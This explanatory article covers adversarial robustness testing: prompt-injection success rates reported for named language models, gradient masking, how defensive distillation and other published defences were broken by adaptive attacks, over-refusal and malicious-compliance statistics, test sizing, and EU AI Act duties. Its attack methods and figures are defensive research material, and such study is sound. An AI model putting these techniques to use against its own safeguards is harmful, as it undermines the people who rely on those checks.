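An attack's success rate depends heavily on where the model is working and how many attempts the attacker gets. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts at prompt injection failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1%.

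Later models do much better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results that Anthropic published in its card for Opus 5. They come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, the security company where several of the circuit-breaker researchers worked. For the main result in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI used its own automated attackers. Gray Swan also runs a public tracker that it says it funds itself, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports some of the tracker's results.

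| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, in Anthropic's card | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same | 15 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | The same | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own attackers | Average per attempt | 0.21% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 2.3% |
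| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 94.3% |

Astra's 0.21% and Opus 5's 0.2% come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable. OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red and then measured its resistance with GPT-Red's evaluations, so the result may overstate how well Astra would do against other attackers. OpenAI took more care with its jailbreak tests, where half of the fixed prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data.

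Anthropic also reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which prompted The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Zero failures in 129 scenarios would be unsurprising even if the true failure rate were as high as 2%, and a browser agent may visit thousands of pages a day. The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

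A model's resistance can also improve in one respect and decline in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test, but also says the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. In tests of coding and computer use, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, and refused malicious requests least often. It seems to have become more willing to help with both kinds of request rather than better at telling them apart. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* cover.

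Anthropic's small model Haiku 5.5 makes fewer errors of both kinds than Haiku 4.5. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), it wrongly refused 0.82% of harmless requests in Anthropic's tests, down from 3.05%, and refused 84.3% of malicious coding requests, up from 66.6%. On a Gray Swan benchmark, it was less resistant to prompt injection than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use, where Opus 4.6 had also done badly. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and refuses fewer harmless ones.

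Most of these refusal rates are for the model alone, without the guard classifiers used in deployment. Anthropic has temporarily given Opus 5.5 a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to lower the classifiers' false-positive rate, so users may have more harmless requests blocked than the model's own refusal rate suggests.

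## Testing a hardened model and keeping it hardened

When an attack fails, either no permitted change to the input fools the model or the attack missed the changes that do. A developer who hopes the model is robust has little reason to find out which. Robustness figures have repeatedly fallen sharply when someone else ran a better attack.

### Gradient masking

Many of these collapses are caused by gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner use the term in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) for a defence that "does not have useful gradients" for an attack to follow. The adversarial inputs still exist, but a search that relies on the gradient can't find them.

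They describe several ways this happens and how an attacker can get around each. Rounding leaves no gradient, or a wrong one, a problem that BPDA solves. A random step, such as cropping each image differently, gives a new gradient on every run, so the attacker averages over many runs. A long loop of computation can shrink the gradient to almost nothing. If the loop replaces each image with the nearest one a generator can produce, the attacker can skip the loop by searching only among the generator's images, which the defence leaves unchanged.

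Athalye and colleagues also list five signs of masking:

- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, as they did against Habibi and colleagues' oscillating network.
- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- Random changes find errors that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger perturbation budget doesn't make the attack more successful.
- An unlimited budget doesn't bring success to 100%.

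The last sign is easy to check. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every picture into the same flat grey. A deterministic classifier gives that grey a single label, so its accuracy on ten equally common classes can be at most 10%. An attack with this budget that leaves the model with 30% accuracy is therefore broken.

An attack that gains nothing from more steps is harder to interpret. It may already have found all the errors it can, or it may never have had a gradient to follow. Raising the perturbation budget helps distinguish the two cases, because a working attack should then succeed more often.

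Researchers began to use the five signs as a checklist for showing that a new defence doesn't mask gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that the list doesn't cover every case, so a defence can pass even when its results come from masking. Athalye and colleagues had already warned that the list might be incomplete. Any of the signs is a good reason to distrust a test, but their absence is only weak evidence that the model is robust.

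### The case of defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to train a small network to imitate a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned it into a defence. It depends on the formula that converts a network's raw scores z into probabilities:

P(label i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more even. The developer trains a network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records the probabilities it gives each training image. A handwritten 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1". The developer then trains another network of the same design on these probabilities instead of the plain labels, again at the same temperature. The developer sets T back to 1 when the second network is in use.

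Papernot and colleagues expected the softer labels to make the network less sensitive to small changes, and their first results looked excellent. Distillation cut the success rate of an attack that changes a limited number of pixels from 95.89% to 0.45% on a network for handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method.

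Papernot and colleagues found that distillation could reduce the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰, which they took as evidence of a smoother network. The formula suggests a different explanation. To give one label 90% and another 10% at T = 100, a network needs raw scores about 220 apart (100 times the natural logarithm of 9). When T returns to 1, the same scores give the weaker label a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁵, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero, and the gradient vanishes too. But changing T doesn't change which score is highest, so the same images fool the network at either temperature.

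*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) confirmed this the same month. The absolute values of the raw scores added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by T before computing the gradient and made two other small changes to the attack. The modified attack made the distilled network give digits a label of the attacker's choice 96.4% of the time, by changing 4.7% of the pixels. It succeeded 86% of the time against an undistilled network, although they had tuned it for distilled ones.

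A month later, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, their stronger attacks succeeded every time against distilled networks under all three distance measures they used. Distillation may have helped a little, since the average ℓ2 change needed on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.33 to 0.60. Raising the temperature had seemed to help a great deal against the old attack, but it gave no extra protection against the new one. Carlini and Wagner couldn't explain why the fast gradient sign method still failed after the division by T.

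MITRE ATLAS's entry on model hardening, revised on 31 July 2026, still lists defensive distillation as a technique. The entry has no references and doesn't mention the 2016 attacks. The ATLAS entry on cleaning inputs recommends testing against attackers who know about the cleaning step, and the hardening entry would benefit from similar advice. Developers who use the list can leave out defensive distillation.

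### Re-tests of published defences

Other defences failed as distillation had. Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted for 2018. Seven relied on masked gradients. The team's attacks defeated six of those completely, cutting their accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and defeated the seventh partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training. Madry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

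Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. Almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined 13 recent defences from three leading conferences and got past every one. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, but they reported on all the ones they chose.

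The earlier adaptive tests had failed because some researchers reused an attack that broke an older defence without adjusting it to the new one. Others chose a loss that didn't match the attacker's goal, so even inputs that maximised it might not have fooled the model. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Several defences combined with adversarial training also did worse than adversarial training alone, because the defence weakened the attack used in training and the model learned from poor adversarial examples.

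One of the 13 was k-Winners-Take-All, the 2020 defence by Xiao and colleagues whose accuracy under attack AutoAttack had already cut from 52.4% to 18.5%. It keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values are kept, which makes the output jump and leaves the gradient useless. According to RobustBench, one run of Auto-PGD and 30 of the Square Attack lowered the accuracy further, to 7.4%. Tramèr and colleagues' own attack lowered the accuracy of a different network with the same defence to 0.16%.

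The same thing has happened with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own. Language models may change that. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a 2025 benchmark in which the best agent succeeded on 75% of simplified exercises but only 13% of real defences in their original code. Models have improved much since then, so the 13% figure is probably out of date. An automated attack is worth trying before paying an expert, but a failed one would be little evidence that the model is robust.

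### RobustBench's two scores

The RobustBench organisers run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves. They also record a "best known" robust accuracy, the lowest that AutoAttack or any other attack has produced (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020, *RobustBench*). Anyone can submit an attack result that lowers this figure, and a warning flag marks models for which AutoAttack may be unreliable.

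The ranking excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models with randomised outputs, and models that run an optimisation loop on each input. Croce and colleagues say that such designs usually make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and that no standard test works well on all of them. They accept that excluding them could bias the ranking. The rule against randomness would exclude most diffusion purifiers and the oscillating network, so the network's 76.63% isn't comparable with the ranking's figures.

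The table gives both scores for some of the CIFAR-10 entries.

| Network | AutoAttack | Best known | What lowered the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 73.71% | – |
| The same with MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% | Auto-PGD with BPDA |
| MixedNUTS | 70.08% | 69.71% | An adaptive version of AutoAttack |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | Images made to fool the network it was built from |
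| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | Repeated Square Attack and Auto-PGD |

The record by best-known score is 73.71%, since MeanSparse drops just below the network it modifies. Stable Neural ODE also falls below its starting network, which has a best-known score of 66.56%. In both cases, the added part seems to have hidden errors from AutoAttack without removing them.

Only five of the 98 hardened networks in this ranking have scores that differ by more than 0.2 points. This is some evidence that AutoAttack tests ordinary adversarially trained networks well. But for many of the other 93, the scores may agree only because nobody has submitted a stronger attack.

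### Training runs that only look robust

Even a well-tested training method can produce a masked model by chance. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings, changing only the random seed, which determines such things as the starting weights. Two of the runs gave these results:

| | Stable run | Unstable run |
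|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| Ten-step gradient attack | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| Square Attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

A developer who compared the runs only on clean accuracy and the ten-step attack would choose the unstable run, which is about half as robust. The Square Attack's success against that run suggests masking.

With these settings and a TRADES weight of 3, seven of ten runs were unstable, meaning that accuracy was at least 8 points higher under the gradient attack than under the Square Attack. All ten runs were unstable at a weight of 1, and none were at a weight of 6. Smaller batches and larger parameter updates also made instability more common.

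Li and colleagues trace the problem to the part of TRADES that compares the network's outputs for an attacked image and the original. Training can reduce the difference between them by making the network robust, or by distorting its scores so that the training attack no longer finds a harmful change. In some unstable periods, the network classified attacked training images more accurately than unaltered ones, which shouldn't happen if the attack works.

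They detect this with a measure of how much an attack could still gain:

FOSC(x′) = max over permitted x″ of (x″ − x′) · ∇L(x′)

Here x′ is the attacked image and ∇L is the gradient of the loss at x′. If a pixel can still move by 0.02 in a direction that raises the loss by 5 per unit, it adds 0.1 to the total. A pixel that has already moved as far as it can in that direction adds nothing. A total near zero means the attack can gain little more by following the gradient, while a sudden rise during training suggests masking. Li and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the training images when the total passes a threshold. Some runs also recovered without intervention.

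The finding means that a good result for one training run doesn't guarantee a good result for the next, so developers need to test the exact copy they intend to release. It doesn't discredit TRADES as a method. RobustBench lists the original TRADES network at 53.08% under AutoAttack, not far below the 56.6% its developers measured with a weaker attack.

### A test plan

Testing should begin with a baseline model that has the same architecture and training data but no hardening. Without it, testers can't tell how much the hardening helped against adversarial inputs or how much it raised the error rate on ordinary ones. Because results vary between training runs, it is best to train both versions several times if the budget allows.

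The next step is to measure both error rates on ordinary inputs. The tester should set both models to the same false-positive rate and then compare their misses. Under attack, the tester should measure the rates of both misses and false positives that the attacker causes. A single robust accuracy figure combines these two rates, so it can hide that a model resists one kind of attack by becoming more vulnerable to the other.

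Standard attacks come next, because they take little effort to run and expose many weak defences. Image classifiers can be tested with AutoAttack, and phishing or malware detectors with an automated search over changes that keep the phishing page or malware working. The tester should look for signs of masking here, and repair any attack that shows them before relying on its results.

If the model passes, someone outside the team should design an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 defences, nearly all of which had already been through an adaptive test by their own developers. Developers know why their defence ought to work and tend to stop when an attack fails, whereas an outsider looks for reasons it might not work. The outsider needs the weights, the code and every filter around the model, and should be free to attack the whole system or only its weakest part. The report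 should include how long the attacker worked and which approaches failed, since surviving two days of attack is much weaker evidence than surviving two months.

The last step tests the model on types of attack left out of training. A developer who trains a phishing detector on pages with blurred and cropped logos could reserve for this test pages with the company name removed or the HTML rewritten. If the detector misses 10% of the pages with blurred logos but 60% of those without a company name, it has mostly learned to catch the particular attacks it was trained on. Once the developer adds pages without names to the training data, the next test needs a different type of attack.

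Models can do very poorly on unseen attacks. Talluri cites a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models with nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Against the worst attack in each case, the models did worse than random guessing. This is a severe test because a real attacker may not be able to use all nine attacks, but it shows that an average over attack types can reveal little about the worst one.

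### How many inputs a test needs

For a measured rate p on n independent inputs, the usual 95% margin of error is about

1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

If a model has 70% robust accuracy on 1,000 images, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 2.8 percentage points. Another model with 72% on a different 1,000 images may be no better.

Measuring a low false-positive rate takes far more data. If the true rate is 0.1% and the operator wants to know it to within 0.02 percentage points, the formula gives a sample size of about 96,000 harmless inputs, on which the model would raise around 96 false alarms. With 10,000 inputs, it would raise about ten, and the margin would be 0.06 percentage points, more than half the rate itself.

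| Test | Inputs | Result | 95% margin or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 1,000 | 70% | ±2.8 points |
| Robust accuracy | 10,000 | 70% | ±0.9 points |
| False-positive rate | 10,000 | 0.1% | ±0.06 points |
| False-positive rate | 96,000 | 0.1% | ±0.02 points |
| Random attempts to fool the model | 1,000 | No successes | Rate below 0.3% |

The formula fails when the measured rate is zero, because it gives a margin of zero. The tester can instead find the success rate that would leave a 5% chance of seeing no successes. For 1,000 attempts, that rate is about 0.3%, or 3 divided by the number of attempts.

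That limit applies only to further random attempts of the same kind. In the earlier linear classifier example, a gradient attack could get a harmful image past the detector using about half its budget. Random noise would have to shift the score nearly 30 times as much as it usually does, so the detector would still catch the image in a thousand random trials.

The margins also don't account for the weakness of the attack, and a stronger attack could lower the 70% by much more than 2.8 points. They assume independent inputs, but 96,000 requests from 2,000 people provide less information than one request each from 96,000 people.

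### Keeping the model hardened

After its release, a hardened model faces new attacks and changes in ordinary inputs. The operator should turn every confirmed failure, whether a miss or a false alarm, into a regression test. This is a stored input with its correct answer, which each later version has to get right. For guardrails around language models, MITRE ATLAS recommends adding observed failures to the evaluation data and updating policies and detection rules.

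SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, the description of a conference talk, outlines a process for updating a classifier of harmful prompts. Real attacks arrive too rarely to keep the classifier up to date, so automated agents keep inventing new ones and trying them on the live model. The team retrains the model on confirmed misses and on harmless prompts that it wrongly blocked. They release a new version only if recall, the share of harmful prompts caught, holds up and false positives stay within a fixed limit.

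The description gives no results, but requiring both conditions is sensible, since either one is easy to meet alone.

Running the old and new versions on the same inputs makes small changes much easier to detect. Suppose the old version wrongly flags 500 of 100,000 harmless inputs and the new one flags 560. If the versions were run on two separate samples, the difference of 60 would have a margin of error of about 64, so it could be chance. On the same sample, the operator needs to look only at the inputs on which the versions disagree. If the new version fixes 20 false alarms and adds 80, the margin of error falls to about 20, so the increase is almost certainly real.

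Passing the stored tests shows only that the old failures are gone. The Go program described in the section on network designs learned to withstand known cyclic attacks and then lost to new variations. The operator should therefore run a new search for adversarial inputs against every new version. Reporting recall separately for each type of attack also helps, because as the collection of old failures grows, average recall can stay high even when the newest attack gets through almost every time.

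Users' complaints can also reveal failures, but someone has to check them before the model learns from them. A spammer can report blocked spam as a false alarm, and retraining on that report would teach the filter to let the spam through.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will make this work compulsory for high-risk AI systems. These include many systems used in hiring and credit scoring and some built into regulated products such as medical devices, but not ordinary spam filters.

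These systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their lifetime. Their instructions must state the accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them. If a system keeps learning after release, its developer must limit the risk that biased outputs influence later training. The article also requires developers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control attacks, including adversarial examples, poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and attacks on confidentiality.

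The article sets no minimum robust accuracy, perturbation budget or standard attack, so a developer has to justify what counts as appropriate for the system's purpose. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be weak support for such a claim about a medical device. Talluri cites an analysis by Panfili and colleagues that compares the article's wording with the vocabulary of machine-learning research and identifies legal problems for standards writers.

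In 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was delays in the technical standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for writing. Following a standard creates a legal presumption of compliance only after the EU has published a reference to it in its Official Journal, and only for the requirements that the standard covers. A draft can guide a test plan but doesn't create that presumption.
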